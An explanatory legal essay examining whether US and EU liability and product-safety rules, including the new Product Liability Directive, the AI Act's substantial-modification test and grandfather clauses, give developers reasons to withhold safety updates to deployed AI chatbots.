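# Do liability rules discourage safety updates to deployed AI models?

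## What counts as a safety update, and how a liability rule could discourage one

Product liability law determines when the maker of a product must pay for injuries it causes. It developed around goods that don't change after they leave the factory, but the developer of an AI model that runs as an online service can keep changing it for as long as people use it. Some of those changes are safety updates, which are intended to make a deployed system less likely to cause harm. Some lawyers and companies fear that liability gives developers a reason to freeze a model instead, leaving a deployed version unchanged even though they could supply a safer one.

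Suppose a company's chatbot mostly works well, but complaints show that after several hours with a user in despair, it tends to go along with whatever the user proposes, including self-harm. Three families have already sued over the version now in use, as families have sued OpenAI over its GPT-4o model. The engineers have a change that seems to help and want to release it this week. The lawyers want to know how the families will use the change in court, who pays if the new version harms someone whom the old one would have left unharmed, and whether a regulator has to review it first. Waiting also carries legal risk, because the company now knows about the fault and the next family to sue may be able to prove that it knew.

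### What the company can change

The model is only one part of a chatbot. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. The company surrounds the model with system instructions (text the model receives before the user's first message), filters (separate programs that check inputs and outputs) and ordinary product features. The company also controls access to the service.

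| Layer | A change the company could make | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train the model further on better replies to users in despair | Takes time, and can shift behaviour in unrelated conversations |
| System instructions | Tell the model to stop role-play when a user mentions suicide | The user's own text sits beside the instructions and can work against them |
| Filters | Block replies that describe a method of self-harm | A filter sees only text, and a reply only after the model has written it |
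| Product features | Reset very long sessions | Interrupts many users who were never at risk |
| Access | Close the service to minors, or withdraw the model | Removes the benefits along with the danger |

Filters are among the easiest defences to change. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which compares the defences that operators combine, lists external filters as independent of the model and easy to update, whereas adding a restriction to the weights requires further training. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, keeps its moderation rules in settings outside the model for the same reason. Major model releases are infrequent and costly, so users can spend long periods on versions with known gaps. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) proposes an option between filters and retraining, a small add-on that steers a frozen model towards the behaviour of a safer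 one.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous behaviour in deployed models, gives the fullest list of options. They range from blocking single users and capping the number of prompts to filtering outputs, forbidding high-stakes uses and shutting the model down. The paper separates containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. For the chatbot, resetting long sessions tonight would be containment, and retraining over the following weeks would be remediation. One fault can therefore lead to several updates on different dates, and lawyers may later argue over each one. These options depend on the developer still controlling the model. O'Brien and colleagues regard such restrictions as largely unenforceable once the developer has published the weights for others to download.

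An update can also fix one fault and create another, and the evidence on chatbots is mixed enough to make this a practical worry. In tests of mental health conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that newer versions generally behaved less worryingly than older ones from the same family, except for xAI's Grok models. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of OpenAI's models, rated the older GPT-4o highest for safe advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) followed 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1 health questions. Its safety ratings flagged 19.0% of their conversations with the older model and 27.8% with the newer one, though the later conversations may have differed in other ways. To be sure that a repair works, a developer has to test it, and people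 keep using the faulty version during the testing.

### Strict liability, negligence and defect

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, even without proof that the maker was careless. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the classic example of a soda bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The customer does not have to show that anyone at the bottling plant was at fault.

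Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. If the chatbot company had received complaints about self-harm for a year and nobody had read them, a jury could well find it negligent. The legal publication Lawfare notes that courts judging an AI developer's care would look at expert opinion, safety statutes and industry standards, among other things.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law entitles people to expect, though the exact test varies by jurisdiction. An airbag that doesn't open in a crash is defective, and because it departs from its own design, the fault is a manufacturing defect, like the fracture in the bottle. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that this way of thinking suits physical goods better than AI software. No blueprint specifies what a chatbot should answer, so there is seldom a clear departure from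 the design. Plaintiffs will more often argue that the design itself is unsafe.

According to Sharkey, most American courts decide design claims by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness. The plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed when the maker sold the product. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, put "strict" in quotation marks when they discuss such claims, because the claims depend so heavily on what was reasonable that they closely resemble negligence. Their example of an alternative design is the same medical software trained on a larger or less biased set of patients. A working safety update looks a lot like an alternative design, which is a large part of why lawyers worry about it. The update makes it easy to imagine that the company could have built the safer version by the day of sale,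 though it does not prove this.

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, the court let a design claim proceed against the developer of an AI companion (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*). In July 2025, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) noted that courts had treated chatbots as products only at the earliest stage of a lawsuit, before either side had gathered evidence. A developer may still face negligence claims even if its chatbot is not a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a California court that refused to treat social media platforms as products but allowed negligence claims against them. In March 2026, a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for negligent design and operation.

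### Five ways the law bears on the choice

An update may itself cause harm, and the company may have to pay for it. In July 2024, software from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, apparently because of a rushed and untested update (Musser, 2025). Fear of having to pay for such harm is partly healthy, since it makes companies test. Whether it also discourages safety updates depends on what companies pay if they do nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot contributes to 100 serious injuries a year, and that an update would prevent 60 of them but cause 5 new ones. A company that pays for every injury would pay for 45 instead of 100 if it updated. A company that pays only for injuries caused by its changes would pay for 5 instead of none, so it has a reason to leave the chatbot alone. Gringras discusses an American doctrine that could produce this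 kind of imbalance, under which someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help and then falling short. By that reasoning, a company might face more liability for a crisis-detection feature that misses a crisis than for having no such feature.

Plaintiffs may also use the update as evidence against the old version. A later fix is a repair, redesign or warning introduced after an injury (American lawyers say "subsequent remedial measure"), and it can suggest that the company should have made it sooner. This gives companies a reason to freeze a model. The better the fix works, the more it helps the plaintiff, and it bears on every open claim over the old version. The worry is much older than AI. *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) bars evidence of later fixes from American federal trials when it is offered to prove negligence or a defect, but lets courts admit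 it for some other purposes. The committee that drafted the rule said its "more impressive" reason was a policy of encouraging added safety, or at least not discouraging it.

A large enough change may legally turn the product into a new one. EU lawyers call this a substantial modification. The new product may have to meet duties that the old one avoided under a grandfather clause, a rule that exempts existing products until someone changes them. This gives companies a reason not to update a model, but mostly when the change is big. It could also affect which part of the system a company changes. A new filter is less likely than a retrained model to cross the threshold, so a company might settle for the filter even where retraining would protect people better.

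Liability for failing to update gives companies a reason to release safety updates. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) can hold manufacturers liable for failing to provide safety updates while they control the product. In the United States, Sharkey points to a duty to warn after the sale, which arises when a seller knows or should know that its product poses a substantial risk. This is a weaker incentive to update, because a company can satisfy the duty without repairing anything. Negligence law may add to the incentive, since plaintiffs have an obvious argument against a company that keeps serving a version it knows to be dangerous.

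Finally, the change may need re-approval, meaning a new regulatory review or a new assessment of whether the product conforms to the rules. This favours freezing the product whether or not anyone ever sues. Evans and Pasquale quote the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, as admitting that the traditional review before sale may delay patients' access to important software improvements.

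Re-approval is easily confused with liability, but it applies before a change is released, and the company has to wait even if the change is flawless. Liability applies after harm, when somebody sues, so a company can release an update immediately and take the risk. Sharkey would like AI to face both kinds of control, as drugs do. Lawyers often discuss the two together. For example, HLC's *Litigation readiness strategies for evolving AI product liability rules* warns in a single sentence that courts and regulators differ over updates that alter a device's performance. The remedies are also different. The FDA can authorize some changes to a medical device in advance, which shortens the wait but does not resolve a jury's questions about the old version. Similarly, a rule of evidence like Rule 407 does not help a company that is still waiting for a regulator's approval.

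### The claim at its strongest

A developer that looks only at its own accounts will release a safety update when

S + G > C + N + E + L + R

On the left, S is what the developer saves in damages for future injuries, and G is the custom and goodwill that a safer version brings. On the right, C is the cost of building and testing the update, N the damages for injuries that the update causes, E the extra damages on claims over the old version, L the cost of the updated model counting as new in law, and R the cost of re-approval. The public wants the update if the injuries it prevents outweigh the injuries it causes and the cost C. If the developer has to pay in full for injuries from either version, S and N bring its interest fairly close to the public's. E does not, because it grows with the developer's past liabilities and is unrelated to how dangerous the new version is. L may also have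 little to do with that danger. S shrinks towards zero if the developer owes no damages for leaving the old version unchanged.

The claim is that N, E or L leads developers to hold back updates that would on balance prevent injuries, and that this happens often enough to matter. A stronger version adds that a cautious legal department may prefer that nobody looks for faults, if knowing about a fault creates a duty and fixing it creates evidence.

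Opponents think S and G usually prevail. According to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, the California Supreme Court admitted evidence of a later fix in *Ault v. International Harvester*, a strict liability case, because it believed that a large corporation worried about its image and future lawsuits would make the repair anyway. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) sets out the wider case that liability gives companies a financial reason to find risks and build protections. That argument is mainly about what happens before release, though, and liability might make a model safer at release while still making later safety updates less common.

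The best evidence that liability rules discourage safety updates would be a developer that had a fix ready and held it back, with documents or testimony showing that it did so for fear of lawsuits. A fall in updates after a change in liability law would also be evidence, provided that the companies needed no permission to update. Experiments in which jurors punish defendants for later fixes would show that a fix can hurt a defendant in court, but not whether companies know this and act on it.

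Evidence against the claim that liability discourages safety updates would include developers continuing to fix a fault while in court over it, or update rates staying the same when liability law changes. A frozen model is weak evidence on its own, because companies have many other reasons to leave a model unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues mention customers whose own applications break, revenue lost to less careful competitors, and service contracts that leave the developer too little room to restrict a model. Update counts also do not show how many fixes the developer had but did not use. Some developers may also release fixes without announcing them, in which case liability would be discouraging the announcement, not the update.

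## How the EU Product Liability Directive treats updates and missing updates

EU lawmakers wrote Directive 2024/2853 partly for products that change after sale, and software updates appear in its definitions, defences and time limits. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps strict liability. The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn it into national law, and they may make their laws stricter or milder only where the directive allows it. The new rules cover products that companies first place on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

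### Whether a chatbot is a product

Software is a product under Article 4. The recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, mention AI systems by name and include software used over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Pure services and mere information are not products, however, and a chatbot has features of both.

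The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes to distinguish products from services by who uses the software. A taxi company uses its car to serve a passenger, while a private driver uses the car herself. For software, the institute would look at who chose the program, who decides when to run it, who types the input and who checks the output. It concludes that a companion chatbot is clearly a product, giving the example of one that suggests suicide to a lonely user.

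Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, takes a narrower view. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), he told a committee of the German parliament that grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot is information and so falls outside the law, even if it damages someone's health. He relies on the *Krone* judgment of 2021, in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute thinks *Krone* exempts only text that a system displays, not text that it generates. The institute's reading avoids the odd result of exempting most of the harm chatbots can do, since they hurt people mainly through what they write. But only the Court of Justice can settle this, and if Wagner is right, the directive will have little effect on decisions to update chatbots.

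The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. An update that stops a model from discriminating against job applicants therefore does not reduce the developer's liability under the directive, though it may do so under other laws.

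### Control after release, and two separate defences

A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through someone else. It also controls changes by others that it authorises or consents to. The developer of an online chatbot therefore controls it until the service closes. Published weights are a harder case, because the developer can offer a better version but cannot make anyone install it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update where installation was beyond its control, and a court may reduce the damages of a user who carelessly ignored an update.

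To decide whether a product is defective, a court asks whether it is as safe as people are entitled to expect and considers, among other circumstances, when it left the manufacturer's control. Germany's bill to implement the directive, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), goes a little further by basing the assessment on that moment. A hosted chatbot is still under its developer's control when it injures someone, so a court would presumably apply the expectations of that day instead of those on the day of release. If people come to expect safer chatbots, a model that is never updated could therefore become defective.

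Control also affects the defences. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market. This later-defect defence suits a bottle that somebody cracks in a shop. Under Article 11(2), the manufacturer loses the defence if the defect is due to any of these, provided that it was within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
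- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product

For a product that consists entirely of software, the second item alone removes nearly all of the defence. The third matters more for cars, pumps and other machines that become unsafe because nobody maintains their software. The recitals discuss missing updates mainly as a matter of cybersecurity, though the article refers to safety in general. They also say that the directive creates no obligation to supply updates. The manufacturer loses only one defence, and a claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link.

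A separate defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Software and control come up in both defences, but the exceptions in Article 11(2) apply only to the later-defect defence. A developer whose update causes harm can therefore still plead that the fault was undiscoverable. The German bill puts the two defences in different paragraphs and attaches the exceptions only to the later-defect defence.

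The defence that a defect was undiscoverable probably won't help developers often. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer succeeded with the German version. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew, so a legal department gains nothing under this defence by discouraging engineers from looking for faults. The test also covers the whole period in which the developer controls the model. The defence therefore weakens as research makes more defects discoverable while the model is still online, although the directive leaves open whether knowledge gained after an injury can count against the developer. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions. Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's survey of the national laws, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

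### What a better version proves about the old one

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better product or update already exists or comes out later. A family suing over the chatbot cannot win simply by showing that the next version was safer. According to the recitals, the rule is meant to encourage innovation and preserve consumer choice.

The rule limits what a court may conclude from an update but doesn't exclude the update as evidence, whereas the American rule on later fixes sometimes does. The family can use the developer's own tests to show how often the old version encouraged self-harm, and argue that people were entitled to a safer model whether or not a new version existed. They can also point out that the developer must have been able to discover the fault by the time it wrote the fix. Article 7(2) may give them some help, since it requires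 courts to take into account recalls and other safety interventions by the manufacturer. A safety update is arguably such an intervention, though under the recitals an intervention should not by itself create a presumption of defect.

Disclosure increases the risk that these arguments pose to the developer. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence and compile it in an understandable form. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Reed Smith warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers. A judge may therefore read a memo in which a developer's in-house lawyers advise against releasing an update. Such a memo should concern the developer more than how its engineers describe a fault in the update notes.

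### Substantial modification and the ten-year limit

An injured person loses the right to compensation ten years after the defective product came onto the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A second limit of three years begins when the person knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified version, but an ordinary update does not. If a developer releases a chatbot on 1 February 2027 and substantially modifies it on 1 February 2030, the ten-year period ends in February 2037 for the original version and in February 2040 for the modified one.

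A law firm's summary, Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025), correctly notes that a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, but not every update qualifies. The definition refers first to the tests in product safety law, including the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk.

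Many safety updates would fail the second condition. A filter that only stops the chatbot from describing methods of self-harm lowers the risk and creates no new hazard. Retraining that also gives the chatbot new abilities could meet both conditions. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by including likely changes in its first risk assessment. The recitals describe the test more loosely and could be read to cover any change to a product's risk profile, but the articles take precedence.

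Even when the ten-year period restarts, the added cost to the developer of a hosted chatbot is probably small. If the developer closes the service in 2031, nobody can be hurt by using it after that, and the three-year limit will bar most claims well before 2037. The restart matters more for products with long lives. A hospital might use a scanner for fifteen years, and a substantial modification in the ninth year would expose the manufacturer to claims over the modified scanner until the nineteenth.

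### Models released before 9 December 2026

The transition to the new directive gives developers a stronger reason to leave a model unchanged. The 1985 directive continues to govern products that were on the market before 9 December 2026. Its coverage of software is uncertain, and its later-defect defence has no exceptions for updates. The developer of a chatbot released in 2025 might therefore hope to stay under the old law by limiting changes to the chatbot.

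The directive's text only partly supports this hope. A substantially modified product counts as new once the manufacturer makes it available again, which for a software update means the date of the change, according to the recitals. No article explicitly says that such a product moves from the old directive to the new one. But if the modified chatbot is a new product and its developer first supplies it after 8 December 2026, the new directive applies to it under Article 2. An update that isn't a substantial modification creates no new product, so the chatbot should stay under the old directive. No court has ruled on any of this, because the new directive does not apply yet.

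Law firms describe the transition differently. Baker McKenzie (2025) and Wolf Theiss state the basic rule that older products stay under the old regime, and mention no exception. Product Law Perspective (2026) says that older products can come under the new directive through "a later substantial modification or update". The words "or update" go further than the directive. A company that relied on them might hold back even a small repair to its old chatbot for fear of bringing it under the new directive, though small repairs do not have that effect.

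It is also unclear how much a developer would gain by freezing an old model. Each car has its own date of sale, but the directive does not explain whether a hosted model comes onto the market once, when the service opens, or again with each new customer. If each customer counts separately, the new law protects people who sign up in 2027 whether or not the developer changes the model. National negligence law applies to old models in any case, and the new directive covers any new model from its release. So developers do have an incentive to avoid changes, but only to older models, and mostly large changes.

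### One chatbot, three versions

The chatbot from the first section tends to go along with self-harm after several hours of conversation. Suppose its developer, an American company, first offers it in the EU in 2027, and the courts follow the European Law Institute in treating it as a product.

**Version 1 (1 February 2027, no update).** The developer does not fix the fault, and in October a user follows the chatbot's suggestion and is badly injured. The later-defect defence fails even without the exceptions, because the fault was there on the first day. The developer would also struggle to argue that the fault was undiscoverable, since researchers were already testing chatbots for this kind of behaviour in 2026. It is liable if the user proves that the chatbot was defective and caused the injury, though the institute warns that causation can be difficult to prove where software only prompted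 a person to act. If the fault had emerged later, for example because users had learned a new way around the safeguards, Article 11(2) would prevent the developer from using the later-defect defence. Because the developer is based outside the EU, the user can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

Version 2, released on 1 March 2028, fixes the old fault through retraining, but the chatbot now tells some users to stop taking prescribed medicine. One of them does so in April and ends up in hospital. The developer is liable for this defect even though it did not exist in 2027, whether or not the update was a substantial modification and however many other people it protected. (Wagner would exclude this case from the directive as one of bad medical information.) The developer is not liable if a business customer caused the fault by retraining a downloaded copy without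 the developer's consent. If that change was substantial, the customer is liable as the manufacturer of the modified chatbot. If the developer consented to the retraining, the change was within its control and it remains liable.

The developer released version 3 on 1 December 2028, six months after its engineers had a repair for the medicine fault. In September, another user stopped taking medicine and was injured. The December release does not in itself prove that version 2 was defective, but the user can ask for the June test results, which show that the developer had found the fault and knew how to correct it. The developer is very likely liable for the September injury, which it could have avoided by releasing the update in June. If the repair works, it prevents new injuries from December, but the claims over earlier ones remain.

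The developer can be held liable in all three cases, whether it acts or not. If defects cause all the injuries and every victim sues successfully, the developer pays for every injury, like the company in the first section, and the directive favours updating.

In practice, injuries caused by an update may be easier to attribute to a defect than injuries caused by an old fault. Courts presume a defect where a product obviously malfunctions, and a new fault may look more like a malfunction than one that users have tolerated for a year. The old fault might not count as a defect at all, since nobody is entitled to perfect safety. If a court found a defect only in the update, the developer would be better off keeping the old version. Such a ruling seems unlikely if the old fault is a known suicide risk, but more plausible if it is a rare or mild fault that every chatbot on the market shares.

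### Industry's objections and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

German business groups objected to much of the new directive as the government prepared to implement it. The industry federation BDI (2026) opposed the extension to software, the disclosure duties, the easier rules of proof and the end of liability caps. It predicted legal uncertainty and abusive lawsuits, and asked courts to interpret the rules narrowly to protect innovation. The chambers of commerce argued in DIHK's *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that disclosure contradicts the basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to keep elaborate records to guard against speculative requests for evidence.

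A smaller objection concerns who is responsible for an update. Bitkom, the digital industry association, complained in *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that the German draft referred to changes made without the manufacturer's *Einverständnis* (agreement). It wanted the directive's terms, authorisation and consent, because *Einverständnis* has no defined legal meaning. A looser word might make a developer responsible for changes it had merely tolerated. The government kept *Einverständnis* in its bill. The directive's recitals give developers some protection, since a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or by failing to forbid it.

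Wagner said the general complaints came too late. Companies should have raised them in Brussels, he argued, because the German parliament must implement the directive and cannot correct it. He did support the industry's call for better protection of secrets, and proposed a procedure that lets a court examine sensitive evidence behind closed doors. The directive already limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and allows courts to protect trade secrets. The German government estimated that disclosure would cost all companies together about €26,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with the chambers' fears. However, the estimate may omit the cost of keeping records in case of a lawsuit.

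These are mostly objections to liability in general and to the cost of defending a case. They would give a company reasons to avoid selling software in Europe, or to charge more for it, but they do not show that a company already selling a chatbot there would be better off leaving a known fault unfixed.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, to help victims obtain evidence and prove causation in negligence claims over AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, and Wagner thinks it was right to. Without that directive, a claimant who argues that a developer carelessly ignored a known fault has to rely on national negligence law, which varies by country. This is likely to matter most for harms that the product liability directive doesn't cover, such as discrimination.

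The dispute has since revived. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Socialist politician Alex Agius Saliba told the European Parliament that the withdrawal was "a big mistake". A Green member wanted a new liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates what developers must do, but it does not replace a rule on who compensates injured people.

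### Which countries have passed the law

By September 2026, only three of the 27 member states had finished implementing the directive, and twelve more had draft laws, according to Baird (2026). Hungary passed its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that it adopted the law, which applies from 9 December. That brings the total to at least four countries. The Netherlands and Slovakia were also aiming to finish in the autumn.

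Austria will probably miss the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that its draft was open for comment until 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive binds states and does not by itself create duties between private parties. In a country that is late, an injured user will generally have to sue under the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the new directive as far as that law's wording permits. For a while, the same chatbot update may therefore have different legal consequences in Germany and Austria.

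## When EU product rules treat an updated system as a new one

The Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an injury. Other EU laws set conditions for selling a product, and under several of them an update can turn it into a new product. If that happens, the developer may have to assess the product again or meet duties that didn't apply to the old version.

The best-known test is in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The test applies to high-risk systems, which are mostly AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The risk that a companion chatbot could hurt people does not by itself make it high-risk under the Act. The company in the earlier sections could therefore retrain its chatbot without a new assessment under these rules, unless it offers the chatbot for one of the listed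 uses.

### The AI Act's test

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight, cybersecurity and other matters. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

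Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to judge employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, the modification is probably substantial. The change is harder to classify if the retailer retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change how accurate it is for different demographic groups, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr warns that a very broad reading of "substantial modification" could discourage companies from improving their systems. The paper is part of a series supported or advised by several companies, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and such companies have an interest in a narrow reading.

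The word "affects" is awkward for safety updates, because an update that makes a hiring system fairer affects its compliance by improving it. The AI Act took the concept of substantial modification from the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules. Like the Product Liability Directive's fallback test, the Blue Guide counts a change only if it alters the hazard or raises the risk. A court could therefore decide that pure improvements don't count, but Article 3(23) contains no such exception. Schnurr proposes that the Commission's future guidelines look for significant effects on bias or robustness, and he doesn't exempt improvements either.

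Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, considers a company that retrains a hospital triage system during an epidemic and adds constraints to treat age groups more fairly. By Ferrario's criteria, the system is no longer the same one unless the company had planned the changes. The criteria are a philosophical proposal and don't bind courts, but under them a repair can easily turn a system into a different one.

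An update that changes a filter instead of retraining the model may still cross the threshold for treating the system as new. Schnurr lists adjusted filters and replaced guardrails among the changes that can alter a system's risk profile.

How much a new assessment would delay an update depends on the product. For hiring systems and most other listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a regulator. AI in medical devices usually needs an outside assessment, which can take much longer. The Blue Guide says that in either case, companies need not repeat tests on aspects the update doesn't affect.

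### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid the new assessment by describing later changes in the first one. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after release, and the words "not foreseen or planned" in the definition appear to allow it for ordinary updates too. American regulators authorize comparable plans for medical devices. A vendor of hiring software could state, for example, that it will retrain the system every quarter, test the results for each demographic group, and release the new version only if accuracy stays above a set level for every group.

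Such a plan works well for routine maintenance but is less useful for unexpected faults, which may be the ones that most need quick repair. Vendors can write broader plans, but the first assessment then has to cover more possibilities.

A planned change can also make other products perform worse. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company recalibrates a system that predicts the risks of surgery, as its plan allows. A second company's system uses those predictions to decide when to alert nurses on the ward, and it may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes the same problem with general-purpose models, whose developers can change how a medical system behaves by retraining the model it is built on.

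Testing a repair on real users may itself require a new assessment. Developers often send some users to an updated version and compare the results. According to Schnurr, an authority could regard this as either research or deployment of the modified system. If it is deployment, the provider might need the new assessment before the trial. However, the Act separately allows testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, with a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

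Once the Act covers a system, however, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately if the provider has reason to believe it breaks the rules. A provider that knows of a breach therefore cannot lawfully leave the system in use and unchanged.

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original provider to give the customer technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing. Even so, a retailer that discovers bias in its hiring software has a reason to wait for the vendor to fix it instead of fixing it itself.

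### Systems released before the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under the grandfather clause in Article 111(2), a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the amending law, one lawful sale before that date exempts later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design remains unchanged. A vendor that sells a hiring system to one private employer in 2027 could therefore sell the same system to others in 2035 without ever carrying out a conformity assessment.

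A vendor that makes a significant change to an exempt system has to meet all the high-risk duties for the first time. This is a much stronger reason to freeze a system than having to repeat an assessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. A small vendor with a few customers might well leave its old product unchanged.

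Under the original Act's recitals, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an exempt system has never been assessed under the AI Act, so its vendor has no list of planned changes to rely on. The vendors who would benefit most from the exception for planned changes may therefore be unable to use it.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not anyone changes them, so freezing a public employer's hiring system would postpone the duties by at most two years and eight months. Under other fixed deadlines, developers gain nothing by leaving a system unchanged. Generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as machine-made, and general-purpose models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their own rules.

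The Act's prohibitions also apply to systems already on the market. Since 2 December 2026, they have covered systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without consent and lack reasonable safeguards, including measures to correct reported misuse. This comes close to requiring developers of image generators to update them.

Staying exempt from the high-risk rules can also help a defendant in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it doesn't comply with mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage, and a claimant can't use that presumption where the rules don't apply. Exempt systems remain subject to the rest of liability law.

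### Modified general-purpose models

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. They must document their models and adopt a copyright policy, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. According to Schnurr's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

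The guidelines mainly use computation to determine whether a modifier becomes a provider. As a rule of thumb, it does if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴, and a safety retraining of 10²¹ operations would use a thousandth of that. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier that becomes a provider has a provider's duties only for its modification.

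The original developer is in an easier position because the guidelines treat everything it does to a model after the main training run, whether before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Retraining the model for safety therefore doesn't create a new one, so these rules give the developer no reason to avoid retraining.

A company that changes a chatbot's purpose from general use to ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing the change takes.

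### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and connected devices, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must repair vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period, which lasts at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must normally supply security updates free of charge and, where technically feasible, separately from updates that change what the product does. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

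The duty concerns cybersecurity, so it doesn't require a company to correct a chatbot that goes along with self-harm. It applies to software that customers install and the remote services this software depends on, but generally not to a service that people use only through a web browser.

The Act's definition of a substantial modification closely resembles the AI Act's, as Schnurr points out. However, its recitals clarify that a security update is not a substantial modification if it is designed to lower the cybersecurity risk and leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged. The AI Act has no similar clarification for safety updates. In draft guidance that Schnurr recommends as a model for the AI Act, the Commission asks whether an update opens new ways to attack the product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

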